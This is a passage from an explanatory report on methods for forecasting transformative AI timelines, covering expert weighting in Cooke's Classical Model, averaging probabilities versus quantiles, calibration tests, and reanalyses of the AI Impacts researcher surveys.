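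Performance weights won because their forecasts were narrower, although equal weights had better average accuracy, 0.54 against 0.43. In the first 33 of these studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights gave about twice the information of equal weights once the analyst used at least half of the seed questions to set them. A funder who mainly wants trustworthy tails for TAI therefore has no reason in these data to abandon equal weights. The case for performance weights is that they give a much narrower forecast for a modest loss of accuracy. They roughly doubled the combined score when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, but otherwise raised it by only about 20%.

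### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

A linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date. The alternative is to average their dates for each probability, so the combined median is the mean of their medians, and likewise for every other quantile. Averaging dates is easier because it needs no curve between the stated points, but, like averaging experts' limits in IDEA, it can give a result where nobody expects TAI.

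Two forecasters might have bell-shaped curves, one with a median of 2032 and a standard deviation of 3 years, and the other with a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of 6 years.

| | 90% range | Density in 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2027–2037 | 0.1% a year |
| Second forecaster | 2040–2060 | 2.2% a year |
| Average of probabilities | 2028–2058 | 1.2% a year |
| Average of quantiles | 2034–2048 | 8.9% a year |

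Averaging quantiles gives a single peak in 2041, while averaging probabilities keeps a separate peak for each forecaster. Quantile averaging also fails when a forecaster has no 90% date because she gives "never" more than a 10% chance.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) argues for averaging quantiles. It proves that both methods give the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. It also argues that the shape of the quantile average can make it the better forecast even when the probability average is already overconfident. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* (Yu, Taylor and Meng) adds that a linear pool, which averages probabilities, can be too wide. The pool includes the experts' disagreement as well as the uncertainty each expert stated, so it overstates the uncertainty if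 every expert is calibrated.

Most of the experts in Cooke's data weren't calibrated, and the extra width compensated for their narrow ranges. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2023) applied the accuracy test to three kinds of combined forecast in the 49 studies.

| Combined forecast | Studies in which it failed at the 5% level | Studies in which it failed at the 0.1% level |
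|---|---|---|
| Average of quantiles | 28 | 15 |
| Average of probabilities, equal weights | 2 | 1 |
| Average of probabilities, performance weights | 3 | 1 |

Combining the experts' distributions first helps even if the user wants only a best guess. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared several point forecasts with the simple average of the experts' medians. The median of the equally weighted pool improved on that average by 46%, and the median of the performance-weighted pool by 65%. Averaging probabilities is the safer default for forecasts about AI, since those forecasters' ranges are probably too narrow as well.

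### Hiding the quartiles

Averaging probabilities requires a curve for each expert. The Classical Model normally joins the stated points of the cumulative curve with straight lines. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with the metalog, the flexible smooth family, using 6,864 estimates from 530 experts in the same 49 studies.

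Seventeen of the studies had asked for the 25% and 75% points as well as the usual three, so the true shape between those three points was partly known. Rongen and colleagues hid the two extra points, fitted both curves to the other three, and looked up the probability that each curve put at or below the expert's 25% point. A perfect curve would give 25%. Since the 25% point lies between the expert's 5% and 50% points, which the curve is fitted to, the result must be between 5% and 50%, so the error can range from 20 percentage points too low to 25 too high.

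Both curves often missed by a wide margin, and Rongen and colleagues concluded that neither had any real power to predict the hidden quartiles. They show the errors as histograms and don't report an average. The histograms for straight lines have a spike at 2.5 points, because in about 20% of the estimates the expert had put her quartile exactly halfway between the neighboring points, where a straight line gives 27.5% instead of 25%. If her three other points are evenly spaced, a metalog gives that halfway value 18.7%, an error of 6.3 points.

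Straight lines did better on average, even though experts presumably don't imagine densities that jump. The metalog usually put too much probability between the quartiles, because the experts' distributions were flatter in the middle than its bell shape. It was also harder to fit, because very lopsided answers needed an artificial upper or lower limit. Many sets of five points had no valid metalog, so Rongen and colleagues had to join two metalogs at the median.

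The spike suggests that some experts found their quartiles by taking midpoints, not by drawing on a detailed belief. Part of the error may therefore be noise in their answers, which no curve could predict. The test also measures agreement with what the expert said, not with the truth. That is the relevant standard for representing a forecaster's beliefs, and an interpolated probability can easily miss it by several points. A dip like the one in Cotra's 2022 forecast would be no evidence about the forecaster if one of the probabilities behind it had been interpolated rather than stated.

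Rongen and colleagues recommend asking for more points, which is clearly right for an individual forecast but matters much less for choosing weights. When they calculated weights from five points instead of three, the accuracy score of the combined forecast rose by only 0.008 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across the 17 studies.

### Scores that miss overconfidence

The chi-square test uses only the interval in which each true answer falls. With a full curve, an analyst can use the cumulative probability that the expert's curve gives to each true answer. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the expert is calibrated, and cluster near 0 and 1 if the expert is overconfident.

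Rongen and colleagues tried four scores of this kind. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov score is the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the positions and the straight diagonal that a calibrated expert would produce. The Cramér–von Mises score adds up the squared gaps, and the Anderson–Darling score does the same but gives more weight to gaps near the ends. The fourth is a version of the CRPS that uses positions instead of the original units. The table shows how many of the 530 experts passed at the 5% level.

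| Score | Passed, straight lines | Passed, metalog | Response to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 27% | 27% | strong |
| Anderson–Darling | 46% | 17% | weak with straight lines, strong with metalogs |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | 49% | weak |
| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | 48% | weak |
| Modified CRPS | 32% | 18% | strong |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests miss much of the overconfidence because they give little weight to the tails, where it appears. The Anderson–Darling test was meant to fix this, but straight-line interpolation distorts the tails. They have to extend to the edge of a range that covers everyone's answers, so an expert who gives a narrow range gets very long tails. A true answer far outside her 90% range might then fall at the 96th percentile instead of the 99.9th, so it appears to be only just outside it.

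The modified CRPS detects overconfidence, but it doesn't detect when an expert's medians are consistently too high or too low. It also rewards ranges that are too wide, so an expert could raise her score by pretending to know less than she does. The ordinary CRPS doesn't reward this. Rongen and colleagues advise against using the modified CRPS for weights and keep the chi-square score as the default.

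Their results also give a reason not to tune the weights too finely. When they chose the cut-off to maximize the combined forecast's score, most of the weight usually went to one or two experts. The chi-square accuracy of these forecasts averaged 0.55 when the weights also came from the chi-square score, but only 0.38 to 0.43 when they came from one of the other scores. Equal weights scored 0.32. These figures come from the same seed questions that set the weights, so they make performance weighting look better than it is. Still, the drop from 0.55 shows that the tuned weights depend heavily on the choice of score.

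### Criticisms and replies

The shortage of seed questions is the most obvious weakness. Cooke and colleagues give an example from a 2018 study of ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 questions, and eight of the experts received weight under at least one choice. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their cross-validation supports the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

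An earlier dispute was about how to do the cross-validation. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach in two larger analyses and got conflicting results.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says the chance of heads is 80%, and the other says 20%. They predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight, and the combined chance of tails is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then uses that lower figure to predict the missing tail. Removing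 a head instead lowers the combined chance of heads in the same way.

The bias is real and arises because the weights react strongly to a single outcome, which is also a problem for anyone using the method with ten seed questions. Testing on 20% of the questions reduces the bias, but the test sets then often contain only two or three questions.

Critics also object that the accuracy score isn't a proper scoring rule. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, and an expert can get it only if one answer falls below her 90% range and one falls above. If her ranges contain all ten answers, she can score at most 0.55, so an expert who is sure of the answers can score higher by deliberately missing two.

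Cooke answers that the full weight, including the cut-off, is proper in the long run, over many seed questions. This is only partly convincing, because ten questions are too few to count as the long run. In practice, gaming the score would take more knowledge of the answers than most experts have.

Critics have suggested adding up an ordinary proper score over the questions instead. Cooke objects that an expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads then gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, even though 100 heads plainly refutes her forecast. That is true, but an expert who had said 90% would have a much better total after 100 heads, so the total still ranks the two experts correctly. It is less useful for checking whether either of them is calibrated.

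The newest criticism is that the chi-square test treats seed questions as independent, even though analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If a global recession hits, every growth forecast misses in the same direction, and a calibrated expert can score very badly because of one surprise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated calibrated experts to measure the effect. With 30 moderately related questions, 26% of the experts failed a test that should fail 5%. With 100 strongly related questions, 68% failed. Adding related questions raises the failure rate because the test counts each one as new evidence.

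Calleo's correction estimates how strongly the questions are related and uses this to calculate an effective number of questions. In the simplest version, the analyst divides T by the design effect, which is the actual number of questions divided by the effective number. If expert C's ten questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, her T falls from 10.6 to 5.3 and her accuracy score rises from 0.014 to 0.15. She now passes because there is less evidence against her, although half of the true answers still fell outside her 90% ranges.

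Calleo estimated that the 21 questions in a published study of political violence were equivalent to about 11 independent questions, the 18 in a study of terrorism to about 13, and the 20 in a study of oil markets to about 11. These estimates depend on how the analyst defines similarity between questions, and that choice determines whether some experts pass the calibration test. Across 45 mostly older studies, 75% of the 453 experts failed the original test, and 53% would still have failed if every set of questions had been equivalent to half as many independent ones. Dependence between questions can therefore explain some of the poor record, but probably not most of it.

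Related questions can also distort cross-validation. If an analyst splits them at random, the same surprise affects both parts, so an expert who happened to guess it right scores well in both. Calleo suggests keeping related questions together. Until someone repeats the analysis that way, the 42 wins out of 49 may overstate the advantage of performance weights. In Calleo's simulations, though, the corrected scores produced forecasts that were no better than those from the original scores, and sometimes slightly worse, because the original scores mostly penalized experts who deserved it.

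### Seed questions about AI

Performance on seed questions is useful only if it predicts performance on the question of interest. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seed questions by whether they come from the same subject as the question of interest and whether their outcomes are still to come. This table shows examples of what each type might look like for TAI.

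| | Outcome still to come | Outcome exists, but the expert doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | The best score on a named test of AI research skills at the end of next year | A company's unpublished estimate of how much AI sped up its researchers last year |
| Neighboring subject | Worldwide spending on AI data centers next year | How many years an earlier technology took to reach half the factories in some country |

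Hanea and Nane consider the top-left type the most desirable and the bottom-right type a last resort. The top-left type is also the most practical for AI, because companies may refuse to share unpublished results, and questions about well-known past results would test memory more than judgment.

Hanea and Nane also argue that seed questions should have exactly the same form as the question of interest, because there is no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. For TAI, seed questions would then ask for dates, such as when an AI system will first pass a certain test.

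A calibrated forecaster can fail on date questions, however, if the analyst scores only the events that have already happened. Suppose she gives dates for ten milestones, all with a median two years away, and the analyst scores her after two years. About five milestones will have happened, all before her median. There is a 59% chance that none of the five came before her 5% date, and in that case scoring only those five gives her an accuracy score of 0.046, which is a fail. The analyst can avoid this by counting the other five as falling after her median, or by asking for the value of some quantity on a fixed date instead.

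Seed questions about AI would also be closely related, because the same spending and research advances drive progress on most tests. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a residual correlation of at least 0.5, any number of them is worth at most about seven independent ones. Suppose AI progress speeds up and results on 40 benchmarks exceed nearly every forecaster's median. The forecasters may share a bias towards slow progress, or they may have been well calibrated and faced one large surprise. A single set of outcomes can't fully separate these explanations, so repeating the exercise over several years would help more than adding benchmarks.

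Even a good record over one year may say little about a forecast over fifteen. Imagine that the logarithm of some measure of AI capability grows at an unknown steady rate, with random shocks each year. If σ is the size of the yearly shocks and τ is the uncertainty about the growth rate, the variance of a forecast t years ahead is

σ²t + τ²t²

The second term grows much faster. If σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, a forecaster who allows for the shocks but treats the growth rate as known will give 90% ranges that contain the truth 88% of the time one year ahead. That shortfall is too small to detect with any realistic number of seed questions. Fifteen years ahead, her ranges will contain the truth only 69% of the time, so she would pass the test on seed questions and still be badly overconfident about TAI.

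Short-term questions also don't test a forecaster's judgment on much of what makes TAI uncertain, such as how benchmark scores translate into economic change, whether governments will intervene, and how likely it is that TAI never arrives. They can show whether she understands quantiles and whether her ranges are far too narrow even for next year. That justifies setting a cut-off for the worst performers or asking them to reconsider their ranges, but not giving most of the weight in a TAI forecast to the one or two people with the best scores.

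### One event can't test calibration

Calibration concerns how often things happen, but TAI will arrive at most once. When it arrives, the date will fall in one of each forecaster's four intervals. In the Classical Model, one result inside her 90% range gives an accuracy score of 0.66, and one result outside it gives 0.11. Both scores are above 0.05, so no forecaster can fail at the 5% level, however wrong she was.

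Collecting more forecasts of the same event doesn't solve this. If TAI came earlier than most of a thousand forecasters expected, that would still be only one surprise, because they would all face the same outcome. The same goes for one person who updates her forecast every year. A proper scoring rule could rank the forecasters after the event, but the ranking would mix skill with luck and come too late to help anyone decide how to prepare.

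Years that pass without TAI provide some evidence about forecasters' accuracy. Suppose one forecaster thinks TAI has a 1% chance of arriving each year and another thinks it has a 3% chance. The first gives ten years without TAI a probability of 90% and the second gives them 74%, so ten such years would favor the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.2. They would count far more heavily against someone who had said 20% a year, since she would have given them a probability of 11%.

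## Surveys of AI researchers and the curves fitted to them

No forecaster has a track record on TAI itself, so many people turn to surveys of AI researchers. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Analysts fit a curve to the three numbers each respondent gives for a milestone, but respondents never see it. A headline figure such as "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047" is a point on the average of all those curves.

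### From three answers to one curve

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers answered the first survey, 21% of those contacted from two leading machine learning conferences. The 2023 survey covered six venues and drew 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI would not be much more likely to reply. Some bias remains, since people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. Those who had studied in Asia also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, so a more representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

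Half of the respondents get the fixed-probability form, which asks for the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get the fixed-year form, which asks for the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last date is 40 years, because an early survey used that number by mistake and later ones kept it for consistency. The analysts fit a gamma curve to each person's answers by minimizing the squared errors in the probabilities. They then average the curves with equal weights, which is a linear pool.

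Before fitting curves to the 2023 survey answers, the analysts removed those from 196 people whose probabilities fell as the dates got later. When people typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, the analysts replaced the answer with 100 million years.

Very few respondents to the 2023 survey entered "never" in the text field. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a reanalysis of that survey, includes the raw answers. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years. If even one respondent in 200 had said "never", the mean would have been at least 500,000. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which had a "never" box, about a sixth of respondents ticked it for the same probability. The two surveys had different respondents and definitions, but an empty text field probably also discourages people from saying "never".

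The combined curves gave these dates.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 respondents were also more optimistic about the near term than the 2016 respondents, even though their 10% date for HLMI was later. Seven years had passed without HLMI. Joining the 2016 dates with straight lines and updating on those seven years would move the 10% date to the early 2030s, whereas the 2023 respondents gave 2027.

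### Twice as far away under one form

Both forms of the question concern the same curve, but the fixed-year answers put HLMI about twice as far in the future. In 2023, the median answers to the fixed-probability form were 5, 20 and 50 years. The next table compares the fixed-year medians with the gamma curve that passes through the 5-year and 20-year answers.

| Years after the survey | Chance of HLMI, fixed-year medians | Chance implied by the fixed-probability medians |
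|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 81% |

Changing the form of the question doubles the time to a 10% chance from 5 years to 10, and the time to a 50% chance from 20 years to 40. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after averaging the fitted curves, with a 50% chance after 17 years under one form and 34 under the other. The published date of 2047 weights the two halves of the sample equally, so it falls between their separate dates of 2040 and 2057.

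The gap also appears for single occupations. Adamczewski found that the median fixed-year respondent gave a 50% chance that retail salespeople would be automated by 2043. Only about 15% of the fixed-probability respondents put their 50% date in 2043 or later.

The fixed-year form doesn't always give later forecasts than the fixed-probability form. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the two for ten narrow tasks from that survey. The fixed-year form gave later forecasts for five tasks, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. The effect may be weaker for concrete tasks in the near future.

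*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists sensitivity to wording as a limitation of expert surveys, and nobody has established what causes it here. Laboratory comparisons of the two forms of the question don't settle which is more accurate for distant dates. Grace and colleagues use both because they don't know either.

On one view, respondents have no precise belief for the question to uncover. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. In terms of imprecise probability, a respondent holds a range of curves rather than a single one. If she finds any probability from 30% to 50% reasonable for arrival within 20 years, and any time from 20 to 40 years away reasonable for her 50% date, both sets of answers fit her beliefs.

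This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain its direction. People who are unsure may write down the smaller of the numbers they find reasonable, which would make their forecasts later when they give a probability and earlier when they give a number of years. This is only a guess, but a survey could test it by asking some respondents for the chance that HLMI will *not* have arrived by a given year, since small numbers would then make the forecast earlier.

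Mixing fixed-probability and fixed-year answers in one forecast can create a dip. Suppose someone takes "10% within 5 years" from the fixed-probability medians, and "10% within 10 years" and "30% within 20 years" from the fixed-year medians. The resulting curve is flat between years 5 and 10. Cotra's 2022 forecast may contain a mild case of this. Her other numbers were probabilities for named years, but her 10% came from a passing remark about when her probability would start to climb. If she was thinking of a date for a given probability, that date might be too early relative to her other numbers.

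### Tasks and occupations

The wording of the milestone affects the answers even more than the form of the question does. In 2023 the combined 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, 69 years later. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or come close to it, so FAOL should be at least about as likely as HLMI by any date. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same problem, with gaps of more than 60 years.

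Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations and endorse none of them. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. But that can hardly be the main reason. The combined FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. If the two milestones are the same event and the whole gap comes from that assumption, then

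20% ≥ P(no disruption) × 50%

so respondents would have to give at least a 60% chance, roughly, to a major disruption of science by mid-century.

The respondents may also have read the FAOL question as asking about physical work, or about companies actually replacing their workers, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. The preceding questions may also have affected their answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, they gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest case, they may have answered the FAOL question with that case in mind. The occupations they named most often were in computing and mathematics.

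Asking a random half of the FAOL group for the final date first would be an easy way to test the effect of question order. Until someone does, the gap shows that a respondent's answer for "everything" depends on which parts of it she has in mind.

Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL), and six of those gave only the HLMI date. He therefore merges the two sets of answers, weighting them equally, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

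Where there is room for two numbers, showing the HLMI and FAOL curves side by side is more informative than combining them into a single figure. The combined figure, 2073, averages a forecast that assumes undisrupted science with one that doesn't, and it is far from both published medians. A single figure does, however, make it harder to pick the more convenient date.

### Where the gamma curve misses

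A gamma curve usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found the typical fit acceptable but the worst 15% or so extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance.

In the worst cases, the curve passed through two of the answers and ignored the third. The third was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50%. The reason is the measure of error. If pᵢ is a stated probability and qᵢ is the curve's probability for the same date, the original analysis minimizes

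Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

If the curve gives 100% where the stated probability was 90%, that adds only 0.01 to this sum, while missing the median could add up to 0.25. A curve that can't match every answer can therefore miss the 90% one with little increase in the sum.

Adamczewski argues for the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

Squared error penalizes a shift from 90% to 99.98% about as much as a shift from 50% to 60%, since both are about ten percentage points. Log loss penalizes the first more than 25 times as heavily. It is the better measure if the curve's tail matters, because 90% confidence and near-certainty lead to very different plans. With log loss, none of the curves in his examples completely missed one of the stated answers.

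Fitting by squared error can also effectively discard an answer of "never". If a respondent answers 10 years, 30 years and "never" for the three probabilities, the analysts record the last answer as a 90% chance within 100 million years. A gamma curve through the first two answers reaches practically 100% long before then, which adds only 0.01 to the squared error. The fitted curve therefore makes arrival practically certain, although the respondent said that it might not happen. Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the number they substituted for "never", as one would expect if that answer has little effect on the fit.

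Adamczewski used smooth interpolating curves of his own design to match all three answers exactly. He has published the fitted curves and his code, so others can reproduce the results, but the method for drawing them is proprietary. Other people can't easily check whether that method tends to add humps or thin tails. Public methods could partly replace it. The Johnson-based distribution would cover the fixed-probability half of the survey, as long as no respondent answers "never". The fixed-year half would need something else, such as monotone cubics with a chosen tail.

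Replacing the gamma curves with other families, such as the Weibull, hardly changed the combined forecast, and neither did using the log loss. Adamczewski found this surprising, but averaging explains much of it. If 15% of the fits were off by ten percentage points at the same date and in the same direction, the average would move by only 1.5 points. In practice the errors fall on different dates, and some cancel. A poorly chosen family therefore distorts one person's forecast much more than it distorts the average of a thousand.

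### Means, medians and clusters

How the analysts combine the curves matters far more. They can take the mean probability for each date, the median probability for each date, or the median date for each probability. The two medians give the same curve if the number of people is odd and their curves always rise. In that case, the median probability at date t is at least p exactly when more than half of the people's curves have reached p by then, which is also the condition for the median date for p to be t or earlier.

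The choice between mean and median can change the shape of the forecast before anyone fits a curve. The fixed-year respondents all gave probabilities for the same dates, so their raw answers for HLMI can be combined directly.

| Years after the survey | Mean answer at end of period | Yearly average from means | Median answer at end of period | Yearly average from medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 18.3% | 1.8% | 10% | 1% |
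| 10–20 | 34.7% | 1.6% | 30% | 2% |
| 20–40 | 54.6% | 1.0% | 50% | 1% |

HLMI is most likely to arrive in the first decade according to the means, but in the second according to the medians. About 15% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and their answers raise the mean for the first decade but have little effect on the median.

For FAOL the difference is larger. The mean fixed-year answer for the next 20 years was 12%, and the median was 2%. When Adamczewski looked at individual curves for 2080 and 2100, he found one large group with probabilities near zero and another near 100%. An average of 50% at such a date combines these two groups, and few of the people in them put the chance near 50%.

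When respondents fall into groups that disagree, the mean of their distributions can have a dip that no respondent believes in, and the median can leave out a whole group's view. Suppose 60% of respondents expect TAI around 2035, the other 40% expect it around 2060, and everyone within a group agrees. The median then has a single hump around 2035. If a few people change their minds and the first group shrinks to 49%, the median jumps to around 2060.

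Taking the median of several forecasts can also create a dip that none of them has. Suppose one forecaster is sure that TAI will arrive in 2035, another is sure of 2060, and a third spreads her probability evenly from 2030 to 2070. The median at each date is the middle of their three probabilities that TAI has arrived by then. It jumps from 0% to 12.5% in 2035, climbs slowly to 75%, and jumps to 100% in 2060. The slow climb is a 25-year dip in the yearly probability of arrival.

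Combining forecasts can also hide dips. If many people expect a lull in progress but at different times, the average fills in the lulls. In the AI Impacts surveys, curve fitting removes a lull before the forecasts are combined. A respondent who says 20% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 40 puts only 5% on the second decade, but a gamma curve has at most one peak, so the fit removes this dip. The smooth published curve is therefore no evidence that researchers' own beliefs are smooth.

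Adamczewski used the median for his main result, but he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. His merged curve rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years. With the original method, the same rise takes 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL. The merged curve is the narrowest of the three, even though it combines answers to two questions whose published medians are 69 years apart. Since experts' own ranges tend to be too narrow, the mean is probably the safer choice for a forecast that shouldn't understate the chance of very early or very late arrival.

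Analysts should show the range of opinion around whichever curve they publish. The narrow band in the original charts covers only the sampling error in the mean. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents give probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

### Why averaging the odds fails here

Some forecasters prefer to average odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence. The geometric mean of n people's odds is

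(p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ))^(1/n)

In an example from Adamczewski, one person says 10% and another says 1%. The mean of their probabilities is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is appealing if the second person has good reasons for the extra certainty.

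But a single answer of 0% makes the whole product zero, even if a thousand other people say 90%. A single 100% makes the combined probability 100%, and if both occur the formula is undefined. Such answers are common in the survey. The median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of those respondents would each have set the combined forecast to zero. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values.

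The usual fix is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, such as 1% and 99%, but the result then depends on the values chosen. If half the group says 10% and half says 0%, replacing the zeros with 1% gives 3.2%, and replacing them with 0.1% gives 1.0%. For the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that the geometric mean roughly matches the ordinary mean if all answers below about 10% or above about 90% are replaced. He considers that cutoff too severe, since the survey includes questions about the 10% and 90% dates.

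### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Some of the dates that researchers forecast in 2016 have passed. Levermore examined 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, for which researchers had given the dates by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of succeeding. He allowed a year for development, so the test covered forecasts for the first five and a half years. By his count, AI had done ten of the tasks by February 2023, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine.

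He scored the forecast for each task with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The average was 0.21, where 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Another version of his analysis gives 0.19, but the medians he lists reproduce 0.21.) The score got worse when he lengthened or shortened every forecast by a factor of 1.5.

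The researchers' score of about 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored about the same. The researchers deserve credit for judging the overall pace, which nobody knew in advance, but their views about which tasks would come first helped less. AI moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

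The scoring also needed probabilities for years that fell between the researchers' answers. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10, Levermore rounded down and counted the forecast for year 5.5 as 10%. He thought this was unfair to the researchers, but joining the answers with straight lines gives a score of 0.22, so rounding down did not worsen their score overall.

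A greater uncertainty is which tasks count as done. Labs might have been able to do some tasks that they never attempted publicly, and his 90% range for the number of successes is 7 to 15. If there were 15, the researchers would have predicted much slower progress than actually occurred.

The test used only the fixed-probability answers, since the earliest date in the fixed-year form was ten years away. That date passed in 2026, so researchers can now compare the two forms on the same tasks. For a song good enough to reach the top forty, the fixed-probability answers gave a 50% chance within ten years and the fixed-year answers gave 27.5%. Scoring all 32 tasks would provide the first good evidence about which form works better for forecasting AI, though this evidence would be limited because progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others.

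Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have missed badly. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the next survey, in December 2024, gave a median of about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

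The median alone doesn't determine how surprised the respondents should have been. With a constant hazard, a median of 27 years implies a 7% chance of success within three years. A forecaster with that curve saw an unlikely event happen, while one whose curve began near zero and rose later made a much worse error. Either way, respondents who expected AI to need decades to succeed at mathematics had probably built some of that expectation into their dates for HLMI and FAOL, so the 2023 dates are now a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

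### What other surveys ask

Other surveys define the milestone differently or cover less of the probability distribution. For a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined HLMI as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could reach that milestone before they can do the last few tasks, so the dates forecast for it aren't comparable with those for "every task".

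AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. This date is the median of the participants' individual medians, so it doesn't show how uncertain each person was.

A survey that asks what people expect by a single year is even harder to turn into a curve. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These are shares of people, not probabilities. If every adult thought the chance was 45%, perhaps none would say they expect it.

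In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the AI safety leaders due to attend. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone adopted it. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median for that date was 2030.

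This group is far from a random sample of experts, because people who think AGI is distant have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Some respondents said they gave later dates because of physical jobs, and one put the delay at one to three years. If AI researchers think similarly, physical work explains very little of the 69-year gap between their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

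The organizers didn't ask for a 90% date or for the chance that AGI never arrives. A Weibull curve through the two medians reaches 90% around 2041, and a lognormal around 2046. Both curves assume that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, which the respondents never said.

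## Forecasting platforms, tournaments and expert panels

Forecasters on Metaculus specify the full probability distribution themselves and earn points for it, unlike respondents to the AI Impacts surveys. Other projects collect two or three numbers and fill in the rest of the distribution.

### From a slider to 201 numbers

Metaculus' *Me-calculus* announced at the end of 2016 that users could enter a whole distribution for a number or a date, using a slider to set the center and width of a bell-shaped curve. The curve was a normal distribution at first, and Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* explains the later switch to the logistic distribution, whose heavier tails penalize mistakes a little less. If a forecaster's quartiles are 2035 and 2045, a normal curve puts 0.35% of her probability after 2060, and a logistic curve puts 1.2% there.

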